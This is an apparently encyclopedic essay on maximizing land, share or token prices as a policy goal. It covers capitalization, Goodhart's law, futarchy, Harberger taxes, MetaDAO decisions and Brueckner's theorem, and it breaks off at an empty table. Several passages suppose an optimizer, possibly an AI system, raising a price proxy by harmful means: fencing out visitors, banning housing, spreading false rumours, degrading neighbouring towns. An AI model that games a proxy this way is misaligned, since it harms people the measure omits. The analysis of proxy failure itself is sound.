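# Asset prices as an optimization target, and what they leave out

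## What does it mean to aim an optimizer at a market value?

An asset is something a person can own that brings benefits over time, such as a house, a plot of land or a share in a company. Its price is what a buyer pays today for a claim on those future benefits. A well-run town tends to have expensive land, and a company that makes useful things tends to have expensive shares, so some economists have proposed that town councils and company managers should do whatever raises the value of these assets most. A valuation target is a goal defined by the market value of some set of assets. A town could give such a goal to software as easily as to a council. Whether that would be safe in either case depends on what the price includes and leaves out.

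### How a future benefit becomes a price

Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. If savings earn 5% a year, about $476 put aside today grows to $500 in a year, so a promise of $500 in a year is worth about $476 now. The same $500 is worth about $454 if it arrives in two years and about $44 if it arrives in fifty. The yearly rate of this markdown is the discount rate, and the marked-down amount is the present value of the payment. For a benefit B that arrives every year without end, and a discount rate r, the present values add up to something simple:

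price = B/(1 + r) + B/(1 + r)² + B/(1 + r)³ + … = B/r

Suppose a town opens a park, and living beside it is worth $500 a year to the occupant of a nearby house. At a discount rate of 5%, the park adds $500/0.05 = $10,000 to the price of the house. A savings account with $10,000 in it also pays $500 a year forever at 5%, so a buyer does equally well by paying $10,000 extra for the house or by buying the same house away from the park and saving the difference. The American economist Irving Fisher used the same numbers in *The nature of capital and income* to explain the rate of interest as the ratio of income to capital.

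Economists call this process capitalization: a lasting advantage or cost of owning an asset becomes part of its price. Fisher valued an asset by its net income, and according to Econlib's *Irving Fisher* economists still do. If the town pays for the park with a new tax of $200 a year on each house, the net benefit is $300 a year and the price rises by only $6,000. Prices also depend on what buyers expect. If buyers think the town will build over the park in twenty years, they will pay only about $6,200 extra for a house. If they think there is an even chance that the council will keep its promise of a park, prices will rise by about $5,000 before the park is built.

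That timing determines who gets the money. The owner on the day of the news collects the gain, while a later buyer pays $10,000 for $500 a year and comes out even. A tenant may just pay higher rent. The price may also rise by less than the full $10,000. Hilber (2015), in *The Economic Implications of House Price Capitalization*, argues that capitalization is stronger where regulation or geography limits new building. Where builders can easily add houses near the park, some of the demand leads to more houses instead of higher prices. The $500 is also only what the park is worth each year to the marginal buyer, who is just willing to pay the going price. A family that would have paid $2,000 a year to live by the park pays the same as everyone else, so prices leave out the extra $1,500 a year that the park is worth to them.

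The formula also depends on the discount rate, so a higher price does not by itself mean that anyone expects a larger benefit. If the discount rate falls from 5% to 4%, the park's contribution rises from $10,000 to $12,500, even though the park's benefit is unchanged. Fisher made this point in *The theory of interest* with British and French government bonds, whose market value moved daily with the rate of interest while the income they paid stayed the same.

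### Three market values to choose from

The narrowest valuation target in common use is one firm's share price. A share is a claim on future dividends, so the present-value rule applies to it as it does to the house, with forecast profits in place of the pleasure of a park. A sensible version uses the firm's total market value instead, because a company can double its share price by merging every two shares into one, which makes nobody richer. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, defends this target as good for society at large, not just for shareholders, under some important conditions.

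For a town or a city, the corresponding target is the value of its land. The price of a house covers the building and the ground under it. The park doesn't change the building, which would cost about the same to put up anywhere, so the $10,000 is part of the land's value. Counting only land also stops a council from taking credit for construction. A new $300,000 building on an empty lot adds roughly that much to the value of property in town, but somebody spent roughly that much to build it. The economist Robin Hanson counts all property, not just land, in *Max Local Property Values* (1996), an early proposal for steering local government by such a target.

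The broadest target is the total value of all assets, including firms, land and anything else with a market price. Hanson's *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* adds tradable citizenships. A total this broad removes some bad incentives, because gains made at another asset's expense largely cancel out. For example, a shop that takes customers from the shop next door raises its own value but lowers its neighbor's, and a city that lures residents from another city has much the same effect. However, the total applies the prices of small trades to every asset, so it does not correspond to a sum that anyone would pay. Nobody could sell all the land in a country in one afternoon at that morning's prices.

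### Optimizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is any person, organization or AI system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given goal. A council that compares three sites for a park is a weak optimizer. A program that compares ten million combinations of zoning rules, taxes and bus routes is far stronger, and it may well find options that no council member would have thought of, some of which no member would have wanted.

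People presumably want welfare from either, meaning they want people to be well off by their own preferences. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so the optimizer has to work with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the goal and the proxy as two functions, G and M, each of which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The decision-maker cannot evaluate G, and so picks states in which M is high. The two functions will rarely agree everywhere. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives some practical reasons: whoever compiles a proxy has limited time and money, and information about long-run outcomes is usually not available when the decision is due.

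Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once somebody pursues the measure itself. This happens because the easiest way to raise the measure often doesn't serve the goal.

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, as a remark about statistical regularities that governments try to use for control. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, trace the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) opens with the usual example of schools. Once test scores become the target, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of the quality of the education. The law describes a tendency, with exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's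 law* (2025) includes a formal case in which the proxy stays informative under any amount of optimization pressure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes proxies that look sound under weak optimization but fail, with little warning, when optimization is strong.

### Why a price looks like a good proxy

A market price has advantages over a test score or an official index. The best known is that it combines what many people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is always scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances, much of it in a form that no statistical office could collect. One bidder for the house by the park knows that the lawn floods every spring, and another has heard that the bus route will move. Both adjust their bids, so the price reflects what they know.

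A price also covers the future, which most measures of performance do not. A survey can record what residents think of the park this year, while the price of a house also depends on how good buyers expect the park to be in later years. A price is also a single number, which an optimizer needs. A council told to improve parks, schools and traffic all at once has no rule for judging a plan that improves two of them and harms the other, and Jensen calls it logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension. Finally, traders lose money when they are wrong. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, describes speculative markets as a standing offer to pay anyone who finds and corrects an error in the current price. People who know they lack expertise stay out, and people who wrongly think they have it lose their money and leave, whereas an opinion poll filters out neither group.

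These are good reasons to consult a price but weaker reasons to maximize one, as Hayek's own example illustrates. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Hayek stresses that the users of tin need not know which happened. They should economize on tin in both cases, and the higher price is enough to signal that. He compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. An optimizer told to maximize the market value of the world's tin stocks would try to move the hands instead. A new use for tin and a closed mine would both count as success, although the new use makes people better off and the closed mine makes them worse off.

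### Omission and inflation

A valuation target can go wrong because the price leaves out something that matters to people. This failure is omission. It can also go wrong because the optimizer raises the price by means that help nobody except the owners. This failure is inflation, in a sense that has nothing to do with the cost of groceries. A rough piece of bookkeeping shows how the two relate:

welfare = shared part + omitted part

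asset value = shared part + inflated part

The shared part is the benefits that people enjoy and buyers pay for, such as the $500 a year from the park. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same asymmetry in general terms, noting that a goal and its metric may each have causes that don't affect the other.

The park can illustrate both omission and inflation. For omission, suppose the town's council maximizes the value of the town's land, and it can either leave the park open to everyone or fence it and give keys to the adjoining houses. The open park is worth $500 a year to each occupant. The fenced park is quieter and worth $520, so it adds $10,400 to the price of each house instead of $10,000. Visitors from the next town own no land in this one, so the calculation leaves out their loss. The council therefore builds the fence, and it would do so whether the fence kept out ten visitors a year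 or a hundred thousand. For inflation, suppose the council instead builds no park and forbids new housing. People who need to live in the town bid against one another for the existing houses until each costs $10,000 more. This policy scores the same per house as the open park, but the town has no park, and owners who sell are $10,000 better off only because their buyers are $10,000 worse off.

In both stories, buyers pay exactly what the house is worth to them, given the fence or the building ban, so better information would not fix either problem. (If buyers are badly informed, the optimizer has further options, such as spreading a false rumor of a park.) A town could deal with the fence by adding the visitors' enjoyment to the target at some fair weight. That would do nothing about the building ban, which the town would have to forbid or remove from the optimizer's options. Some actions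 involve both problems. For example, a council that closes a free public beach ignores the people who used it and makes the remaining private beaches more valuable.

Violations of Jensen's conditions also divide into omission and inflation. Jensen argues that social welfare is at its maximum when each firm maximizes its total market value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and that all goods have prices. Externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's smoke, are cases of omission, as are unpriced goods. Monopoly is a case of inflation because it lets a seller earn more by supplying less. Jensen's conditions describe the economy in which a firm operates, but an optimizer with enough reach can change that economy. A firm may increase its market value by buying up its rivals, or by sending its smoke into a valley where it owns nothing,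 and so break the conditions that made market value a good guide.

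## Who has proposed maximizing asset values, and how would it work?

Company managers have long pursued valuation targets, but the most detailed plans for governing by one come from Robin Hanson. They build on futarchy, his proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies expected to score highest on an agreed measure. Hanson thinks national income (GDP) might be a good enough measure, and that elected representatives could improve on it by adding health, leisure or inequality. In separate essays, he has also suggested three measures made of asset prices.

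### How futarchy picks a policy

Hanson set out futarchy in a short manifesto in August 2000. He argued that governments often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, even though some people understood beforehand what would go wrong. Putting those experts in charge would not help, because they might then serve themselves. Under futarchy, voters instead act through their representatives to define a number that officials will measure afterwards, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it.

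Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives an example in *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014). A government has chosen GDP in ten years' time as its measure and must decide whether to bail out the banks. It opens two markets. Tokens in both pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP in ten years, but trades in one market count only if the bailout happens, and trades in the other only if it doesn't. After two weeks, the bailout token has averaged $24.94 and the no-bailout token $26.20. Traders expect GDP to be $1.26 trillion higher without the bailout, so the government decides against it. The government cancels every trade in the bailout market and, ten years later, pays the holders of the no-bailout token.

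The cancelled trades are what make the two prices comparable. Somebody who buys the bailout token at $24.94 gets the money back if there is no bailout, so the only thing that matters to the buyer is what GDP would be if there were one. For a measure M and a proposal P, the rule is:

adopt P if E[M | P] is clearly greater than E[M | not P]

Here E[M | P] is the value of M that traders expect if the government adopts P. The word "clearly" comes from Hanson's rule and matters because market prices are noisy.

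Buterin shows how badly noise can interfere with these markets. Suppose a company's board uses two such markets to estimate how much its chief executive adds to the share price. An analyst expects the share price to be $7.20 in a year, give or take $2.50, and thinks the chief executive accounts for about $0.08 of it. The market price is $7.70 if the chief executive stays and $7.40 if not, which implies a contribution of $0.30. The analyst thinks this is $0.22 too high and would like to bet against it by selling the first token and buying the second. But the chief executive will probably stay, in which case the second trade is cancelled and the analyst is left with a bet that the whole company will do badly. Few people would risk a swing of $2.50 to earn $0.22, so the error may well persist. Buterin concludes that futarchy would suit large decisions better than small ones.

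### City land and the Harberger tax

Hanson argues for using the total property value of a city because people can move. If they dislike a place, they leave or stay away, and its land becomes cheaper. He concedes that the data are poor. Most property is seldom sold, some is never for sale, a sale price reflects only the marginal buyer, and taxes and rent control distort what buyers pay. But he argues that cities are often governed so badly that consistently choosing whatever raises a reasonable estimate of property value would be an improvement.

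He thinks the target fits zoning especially well because the usual argument for zoning is already about property values. A bar or liquor store, for example, lowers what people will pay to live next door. But most zoning decisions are too small to show up in a market in a city's total land value. If the land is worth $100 billion and traders' estimates vary by 1%, the noise is $1 billion, while a park that adds $10,000 to each of 500 houses adds only $5 million.

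Hanson proposes combining futarchy with a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Each owner declares a value for their property, pays a yearly percentage of it in tax, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared amount. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and the tax is 2%. Declaring $400,000 would cost the owner an extra $2,000 a year. Declaring $200,000 would save $2,000 a year, but anyone could then buy the house for $100,000 less than it is worth to the owner. The owner therefore has reason to declare a value close to $300,000. A family that loves the park more than its neighbors do has reason to declare a higher value than they do, so declared values include some of the benefit that sale prices leave out.

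Owners would also declare a second value, which applies only if a proposed zoning change goes through. In Hanson's design, the city decides on one proposal per district per day, and auctions the right to make each proposal a month in advance. To decide, the city adds up the differences between the two values. Most owners declare no difference, so their properties don't affect the sum. Say the owner of an empty lot wants to open a bar, and declares $400,000 under the present rules and $460,000 with permission. Ten neighbors each declare $5,000 less if the bar opens. The sum is $60,000 − $50,000 = $10,000, so the city allows the bar.

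The neighbors in this example lose a total of $50,000 without compensation. Hanson says he tried to have winners compensate losers but could not make it work. He instead proposes rejecting changes that produce too many big losers, which should push developers toward plans that spread the losses more evenly. He also noticed that owners could inflate their declarations during the decision period, so he would rather add up the market prices of claims on each property's future tax payments.

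Another complaint was that people would live in fear of losing their homes. Hanson first proposed letting an owner quickly buy a house back for 1% of the buyer's new declared value. He later decided this was mostly unnecessary, because a buyer who declares a low value can be bought out in turn. That may be right about prices, but it does little for somebody who would rather not take part in an auction for their own home.

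### A nation as an apartment complex

Hanson's target for a whole country is the broad total of asset values, including tradable citizenships. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* compares a country run this way to an apartment complex that maximizes the rent it can charge, minus its expenses. The price of a citizenship would reflect advantages that land prices may miss, such as the right to work in the country, which a buyer could use while living in the cheapest town.

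The comparison also shows the idea's main weakness, which is that the owner of an apartment complex cares how much tenants will pay and would gladly replace a poor tenant with a rich one. Hanson calls the option "simple, if radical" and lists it among several ways of choosing a measure. Another is to let a legislature write and amend the measure. When he polled his readers, the legislature came first and market value second.

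### The sale value of everything people could take away

Hanson's third target comes from *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, which looks for a measure that would let people with different aims live peacefully under one government. He rejects minimizing rights violations because a government could do that by having no people at all. He also rejects neutrality between religions or ethnic groups because it only limits what a measure may refer to and doesn't supply one.

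Hanson settles on ease of exit. People can leave a place more easily if they can take more value with them, so the measure adds up the market price of everything that the people under a government could sell before leaving. He also argues that when leaving is easy, people whose government keeps them from getting what they want will go elsewhere and stop bidding for local assets, so high prices suggest that people are mostly getting what they want. Exit taxes would lower the score, and transferable citizenship would raise it.

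Much of what people take with them when they move, including their skills and reputations, is not for sale. Hanson notes that slavery would put a price on these. Without it, he hopes that the total value of things that can be sold roughly tracks the total value of everything. He leaves open whether to count value per person or in total. A government scored on the total has a reason to attract or keep people, while one scored on the average might prefer that people with little to sell leave. He expects the measure to encourage governments to make more things tradable, and he worries that a complicated version would invite corruption.

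He has done the most to develop valuation targets, but he would not have a government rely on one entirely. His main reservation is that markets discount the interests of later generations so heavily that they count for very little. He would therefore give a large weight to some long-term goal, such as a million people living in space, and base the rest on the sale value of assets.

### Firms and private districts

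Firms are the main precedent for maximizing an asset price, but even there the goal has been hard to enforce. Hanson explains why in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996). Directors are supposed to oversee the chief executive, but often owe their seats to that person. Shareholders can sue, but failure is hard to prove. A shareholder who campaigns for a change bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with all the others, and both law and management obstruct takeovers. As a result, chief executives can collect huge salaries and expand their firms in ways that don't benefit the owners.

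Hanson's remedy is a second market in the company's stock, with all trades called off unless the chief executive steps down within a year. If the ordinary share costs $50 and the conditional share trades steadily at $55, traders think the company would be worth 10% more under somebody else. The board would still make the decision, though directors who ignored such a gap might have to explain themselves in court. In a later interview, Hanson recommended starting with these markets before trying to reform national government. In *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*, the lawyers Abramowicz and Henderson treat conditional markets as one design for companies to experiment with.

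Sites with a single landlord are a closer precedent for a city. The owner of a shopping mall chooses the mix of shops, pays for the lighting and guards, and recovers the cost in rent, so the owner stands to lose rent if a noisy tenant drives away customers next door. Disney went further in Florida. In 1967 the state created a special district around the future Disney World, with its own powers over roads, drainage and building codes, and let landowners elect the board, with votes allotted by acreage. Disney owned nearly all the land, so it in effect chose the district's government until 2023, when the state took over appointing the board.

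Both precedents are limited because a mall or a company pursues its market value under laws that others write and among competitors it can't abolish. Florida, for example, could take back the Disney district. A national government with a valuation target would also write the laws.

### Organizations that follow their token price

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, have put futarchy into practice. They keep their funds and voting rules in software on a blockchain and issue tradable tokens to their members. Buterin argued in 2014 that it would be safer to start futarchy in DAOs than in a country. A government that took literally an instruction to maximize GDP per person might kill everyone who isn't very rich, while a DAO that used its token price only to choose who receives newly issued tokens could at worst waste one batch of them.

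MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, uses prices to make many more decisions. It runs markets for its own proposals and those of other projects that raise money through it. Each proposal gets a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the project's token, and the software carries out the proposal if the average pass price exceeds the average fail price by a large enough margin. A case study, *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), observes that the mechanism rewards proposals that maximize token value. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, markets of this kind governed only $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026.

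In June 2026, for example, a group with about 65% of the circulating ZKFG tokens proposed a buyout that would let all holders redeem their tokens at $0.15 each. Solana Compass reports that the pass price closed at $0.1614 and the fail price at $0.1545, so the buyout went ahead. Multiplied by the 3.0 to 3.9 million tokens eligible for redemption, the $0.0069 gap comes to between $21,000 and $27,000, on trading of about $647,000. Oddly, the pass price was higher than the payout, possibly because the deal would lapse if the buyers failed to deposit the money within a week. Even so, the discrepancy suggests caution about reading a small gap between pass and fail prices as a forecast.

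Other decisions have mostly protected the people who already held tokens. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that in October 2025 MetaDAO's traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at roughly 30% below the market price. The investment fund mtnCapital raised about $5.2 million, but its traders rejected every proposed investment and approved only repurchases of the fund's own tokens. The holders eventually dissolved the fund and shared out the money. The crypto finance firm Galaxy counts this as a success for the mechanism because it may have prevented bad investments, but traders who preferred cash to any risky venture would have made the same decisions. Blockworks' *The Market Said No* describes how traders also defeated an attempt to take another project's treasury in August 2026.

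Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Within two months, some token holders accused its team of misleading them. Blockworks' *Kraken cracks the Fed* reports that the platform's claimed revenue was $2 million, while the actual figure was about $500,000. The holders proposed liquidating the treasury, and the proposal passed because the pass price exceeded the fail price by about 7%, more than the required 3%. Token holders got back more than $5 million. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that the company closed in May and that a co-founder said employees and vendors would not be paid all they were owed. The liquidation was not the only cause, since the company was already short of cash and lost more when hackers attacked a partner. Investors who had been misled also had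 a fair claim to their money. But the staff's unpaid wages could influence the decision only through their effect on the token's price.

MetaDAO's own token shows how loosely a price can follow performance over a few months. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reported in July 2026 that the token had risen 58% in a month, largely because more exchanges had listed it. MetaDAO's quarterly revenue had fallen by almost 80% at the start of the year. The founders' pay also depends on the token's market value. Under a plan from May 2024, they receive 2% of the token supply for each $1 billion of market value, up to 10%.

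People also keep some control over these systems. MetaDAO disclosed to Blockworks that a group of key holders can cancel proposals, and that Hanson advises the project in return for tokens. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such systems need human reviewers to screen proposals, and that these reviewers then become a source of risk. GnosisDAO has approved a more cautious nine-month pilot, proposed by kas.eth in *GIP-145*, which displays each proposal's estimated effect on the token price beside the ballot and lets members vote as they like.

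### Proposals for AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for giving an AI system a valuation target. The nearest thing is a sales pitch from Umia, a rival to MetaDAO, which offers much the same arrangement to what it calls "agentic ventures", but Blockworks Research found no confirmed fundraising by July 2026. MetaDAO's legal entity is already "algorithmically managed", though the algorithm does little more than compare two average prices, and people come up with the proposals. People also come up with them in Hanson's plans. Software could instead keep drafting proposals until it found the one traders would pay most for.

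## When does a higher land value mean that people are better off?

Hanson's argument that people can leave a badly run place is older than futarchy. It began in the 1950s as an answer to a problem in public finance, and economists later turned it into a theorem. Under the theorem's conditions, a town that maximizes the value of its property spends the right amount on parks, schools and other shared services.

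### Choosing among towns

A public good, as the economist Paul Samuelson defined it, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, such as a streetlight or an uncrowded park. Under what is now called the Samuelson condition, a park is the efficient size when one more square meter would be worth as much to all residents together as it would cost. That value is hard to find out because residents have a reason to understate it. A resident who claims not to care about the park may escape the tax and can still walk in it. Samuelson and Richard Musgrave concluded that no market could settle how much to spend on such goods.

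Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local services may be an exception, because people choose where to live. A family leaving the city picks the suburb whose schools, beaches and taxes suit it best, and that choice reveals what the family wants, much as a purchase does. If lifeguards won higher pay, taxes would rise in towns with beaches, and residents who rarely swim would have a reason to leave.

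The argument depends on strong assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. They have many towns to choose from, and no town's services affect its neighbors. Each town also has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, and it attracts or discourages newcomers until it reaches that size. Tiebout's example is a town of 13,000 people who need 500 yards of beach. If the town has 600 yards, its population can't double, because 26,000 people would need 1,000. Anyone who finds the town full has to settle for the next best one, so how well people's towns suit them depends on how many similar towns there are. A perfect fit for everybody could require as many towns as people, which Tiebout thought made little sense as a model.

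Tiebout left land prices out. Wallace Oates added them in 1969, reasoning that if people move toward good services and low taxes, they will bid up house prices there. According to Hilber, Oates found this pattern in New Jersey and took it as support for Tiebout, but later economists rejected the inference. Buyers will pay more for a house near a good school whether the town spends too much on schools or too little. A case for maximizing property value needs the stronger claim that total property value is highest when the town spends the right amount.

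### Brueckner's theorem

Jan Brueckner made that claim in a series of articles between 1979 and 1983. His theorem applies to an open city, which people can freely enter and leave and which is too small to change how well off its residents would be elsewhere.

Suppose an open town has 1,000 houses, which landlords rent to 1,000 identical households. A park of g square meters is worth 20√g dollars a year to each household and costs the town 100g dollars a year, which it collects through an equal charge on every house. Because of the square root, each extra square meter is worth a little less than the one before. If rents rose by more than 20√g, households would leave for other towns. If they rose by less, outsiders would compete for the houses. Rents therefore rise by exactly 20√g, and after the charge the landlords together gain:

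total net rent = 1,000 × 20√g − 100g = 20,000√g − 100g

| Park size (square meters) | Yearly value to all households | Yearly cost | Net rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 22,500 | $3,000,000 | $2,250,000 | $750,000 |
| 40,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $0 |

Net rent peaks where 10,000/√g = 100, which gives g = 10,000. At that size, one more square meter is worth 10 cents a year to each household and $100 to all of them together, which is what it costs. This equality is the Samuelson condition, and the council has met it by watching rents, without asking anybody what the park is worth. At a discount rate of 5%, the park adds $20,000 to the value of each house.

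The general proof follows the same steps. Bayer, Blair and Whaley (2024), in *Does the United States Spend Enough on Public Schools?*, give a short version. A household with income y will pay a rent R that leaves it just enough money for other things, c*, to be as well off as it would be in another town:

R = y − c*

A better park lowers c*, because the household now needs less of everything else to be equally well off, and R rises by the same amount. The increase in each rent is therefore what the better park is worth to the people in that house, and the sum of these increases is the total benefit. Arnott and Stiglitz (1979), in *Aggregate Land Rents, Expenditure on Public Goods, and Optimal City Size*, also find that when people are identical and move freely, total land rent is highest at the best level of a public good. Grossman, Mavros and Wassmer (1996), in *Public Sector Inefficiency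 in Large U.S. Cities*, extend the model to business property, with the qualification that spending is efficient only for the buildings that already exist.

The owners receive the whole gain, as they do with any capitalized benefit, because a tenant who values a park at $2,000 pays $2,000 more in rent. The theorem guarantees only that the total gain is as large as possible, regardless of who receives it.

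The equal charge on each house also matters. Most American towns instead tax the value of a house, which discourages people from living in larger ones. Suppose the tax adds 20% to the cost of housing. A spare room that costs $1,000 a year to provide then costs the household $1,200, so a household that values it at $1,100 goes without. In a 1980 working paper, *Property Value Maximization and Public Sector Efficiency*, Brueckner shows that under such a tax the council still chooses the right park for the houses people have, but those houses are too small.

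### Buyers who differ

Now suppose that the average resident still values the park at 20√g, but the marginal buyer, whose valuation sets the rent, values it at only 10√g. The council then maximizes 10,000√g − 100g and chooses g = 2,500, a quarter of the efficient size. The efficient park would raise total rents by $1,000,000 and cost $1,000,000, so the council would count no net gain from it, even though residents would value it at $2,000,000 a year.

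Arnott and Stiglitz explain why errors in this direction are likely. If two islands differ only in the quality of their beaches, the people who care most about beaches settle on the island with the better one. Someone who is undecided between the islands determines the difference in rent, and that person cares less about beaches than the people on the better island do. Rents therefore understate what the better beach is worth to the people beside it. For nuisances, the error is reversed. The people who live near a noisy road are mostly those who mind noise least, so the undecided person minds it more than they do, and the discount on their rent overstates the harm. A council that maximized land value would spend too little on the beach and too much on quieting the road.

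People differ in more than one respect, though, and the marginal buyer may value a service more than the average resident does. Hilber gives the example of American towns where a typical buyer has children at home and a typical voter does not. House prices there should respond more to spending on schools than to spending on services for the elderly, and the reverse should hold in the retirement communities of Florida and Arizona. In the park example, if the marginal buyer valued the park at 30√g, the council would build 22,500 square meters, more than twice the efficient size.

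Bayer and colleagues show that the theorem can still hold despite such differences if each type of household lives in several towns. Retirees who can choose among forty similar towns will bid for houses near good clinics, and families will bid for houses near good schools. The price of each house then reflects the preferences of the kind of household that lives in it. This seems plausible for ordinary suburbs around a big city, but much less plausible for a place that people value for something they can't get anywhere else, such as the town where they grew up.

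### A park in every town

Rents rise in the example because other towns have no park. Suppose a hundred identical towns each build a 10,000-square-meter park, and households pay the $1,000 charge themselves. A household can now find the same park in any of these towns, so no landlord can ask extra for it, and rents need not rise. Every household is $1,000 a year better off, but land values may not change.

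Separate towns would still have a reason to build parks. A town without one would have to accept lower rents than its neighbors, and its net rent would still be highest with a park of 10,000 square meters, though no higher than before any town had a park. A single authority choosing for all hundred towns would have no reason to build any, because land values would be the same whether every town had a park or none did. The theorem therefore relies on competition between councils, which disappears when one optimizer controls them all.

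An improvement in transport can lower land values even when everyone gains, as Arnott and Stiglitz (1981) show in *Aggregate Land Rents and Aggregate Transport Costs*. The reason is clear in a simple circular city from their earlier paper, where everyone lives on a plot of the same size and travels to the center at a cost proportional to the distance. A household at the edge pays almost nothing for land, and a household closer in pays as much extra rent as it saves in travel. In a city of this shape, total land rent is half of total travel costs, so reducing travel costs also reduces rent.

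Suppose a city's residents spend $200 million a year on travel and $100 million on land rent. New trains then halve the cost of every trip, while the city stays the same size. Travel costs fall to $100 million and rents to $50 million. Residents save $150 million, and landowners lose $50 million. If the residents own the land in equal shares, every one of them is better off. An optimizer that maximizes land value would still count the trains as a loss of $50 million a year, even before including the cost of the trains.

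### When builders can add houses

The example also fixed the number of houses at 1,000. Suppose instead that cheap farmland surrounds the town and builders may put up as many houses as they can sell. A new house, including its plot, costs them $300,000. If the park pushes the price to $320,000, builders can make $20,000 on each house, so they keep building until the price is back near $300,000. More people now enjoy the park and share its cost, so it does more good than before. But the benefit comes through additional houses, and the land is worth about what it was. Judged by land value alone, the park would earn the council little credit, while the same park in a built-up suburb would be credited with $20,000 a house. An optimizer choosing where to put parks to raise land value would therefore favor places where nobody can build.

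Economists disagree about how much the supply of housing matters within a single town. Hilber reports an objection by Glaeser and Ward, who studied Greater Boston. When Saudi Arabia pumps less oil, the price of all oil rises, but Saudi oil doesn't become more expensive than Venezuelan oil. Similarly, a suburb that forbids building should not become more expensive than an identical suburb next door. Hilber answers that plots of land are seldom as alike as barrels of oil. In Massachusetts, he and Mayer found that prices responded more to school spending in towns with little open land, and the pattern held within Greater Boston. In England, he and Vermeulen found that rising local earnings pushed up house prices much more where planning authorities refused more applications. A shortage of open land had a large effect only in highly urbanized areas, and hilly ground mattered less. On this evidence,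 local supply affects how much of a benefit is reflected in prices, and regulation explains a good part of the difference.

The same reasoning applies to whole towns. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* (Gyourko and Tracy, 1986) sets out Edel and Sclar's argument that if there are enough towns with good parks for everyone who wants to live in one, nobody will pay more to get in than the services cost, and the land will carry no premium. So a high price for land in a pleasant town may mean that the country has too few pleasant towns. Founding more of them could make many people better off while lowering the value of land in the old ones. This is consistent with Brueckner's theorem, which ranks park sizes within one town while the supply of other towns stays fixed.

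Landowners don't always collect the premium either. Gyourko and Tracy point out that a town where many people want to live can charge more tax than its services cost and pay the difference to its employees. They found lower property values in cities that paid public workers unusually well.

Even if every council chooses the right park for its residents, the residents may be in the wrong towns. Brueckner constructs an example with two groups of people who want different services. Most of the first group live in one town, but a few live in another town with the second group. Everybody would gain if those few moved to the first town together, but none of them would gain by moving alone. Property values in each town are already as high as its council can make them, given who lives there, so the target gives neither council a reason to fix this.

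### A council that can influence the market

Most of Brueckner's 1980 paper concerns a closed town, whose residents stay whatever the council does. Maximizing property value can still lead to the efficient park there, but only if the council treats land rents, house sizes and residents' welfare as fixed, much as a small firm in a competitive market treats the market price, even though the council's decisions change all three. Brueckner shows that the result is inefficient if the council accounts for these changes and seeks the highest property value it can actually reach.

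Nobody in a closed town has to pay more for a house to get the park, because every resident can already use it, whatever the size of their house. In the case that Brueckner works through in his appendix, the park affects neither how much housing people want nor the rent of land, so total property value would be the same with no park, an efficient park or a wastefully large one. If people used the park in place of private gardens, total property value would be an even worse target, because they would want less land of their own and its price would fall.

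The council could try to behave as if it had no influence, but it would then need to know how much each resident would pay for a larger park if the resident's welfare stayed the same. A council that knew this could work out the efficient park directly, so Brueckner concludes that maximizing property value is not a practical method, contrary to earlier work by Sonstelie and Portney. His conclusion seems right for a closed town but too strong for a small open one with a fixed number of houses, where the alternatives elsewhere determine how well off residents are and the council can just watch what happens to rents.

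An optimizer with wider powers would be closer to Brueckner's closed town, but it could also raise rents by making life elsewhere worse. In the formula R = y − c*, c* depends on how well the household could live elsewhere. If life elsewhere gets worse, c* falls and R rises, although nothing in the town has improved. If an authority that also runs the surrounding towns let their services decay until living there was worth $3,000 a year less to each household, the 1,000 households in the original town would pay up to $3,000,000 a year more to stay, three times the net rent from the best possible park.

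### The Henry George theorem

Another theorem relating land rent to public spending is named after Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer who wanted a tax on land to replace all other taxes. It holds that when a city's population is the best possible size, total land rent equals spending on pure public goods, meaning those that don't become crowded. Land rent here means the rent above what land earns at the city's edge. A tax that took all of this rent would exactly pay for those goods.

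Arnott and Stiglitz derive it for the circular city. Additional residents share the cost of the public good, but they also push the edge outward, so the average journey gets longer. With a public good that costs $1,000,000 a year and suitable numbers for travel, a city of N people has:

yearly cost per resident = 1,000,000/N + 2√N

| Population | Public good, per resident | Travel, per resident | Total, per resident | Total land rent |
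|---|---|---|---|---|
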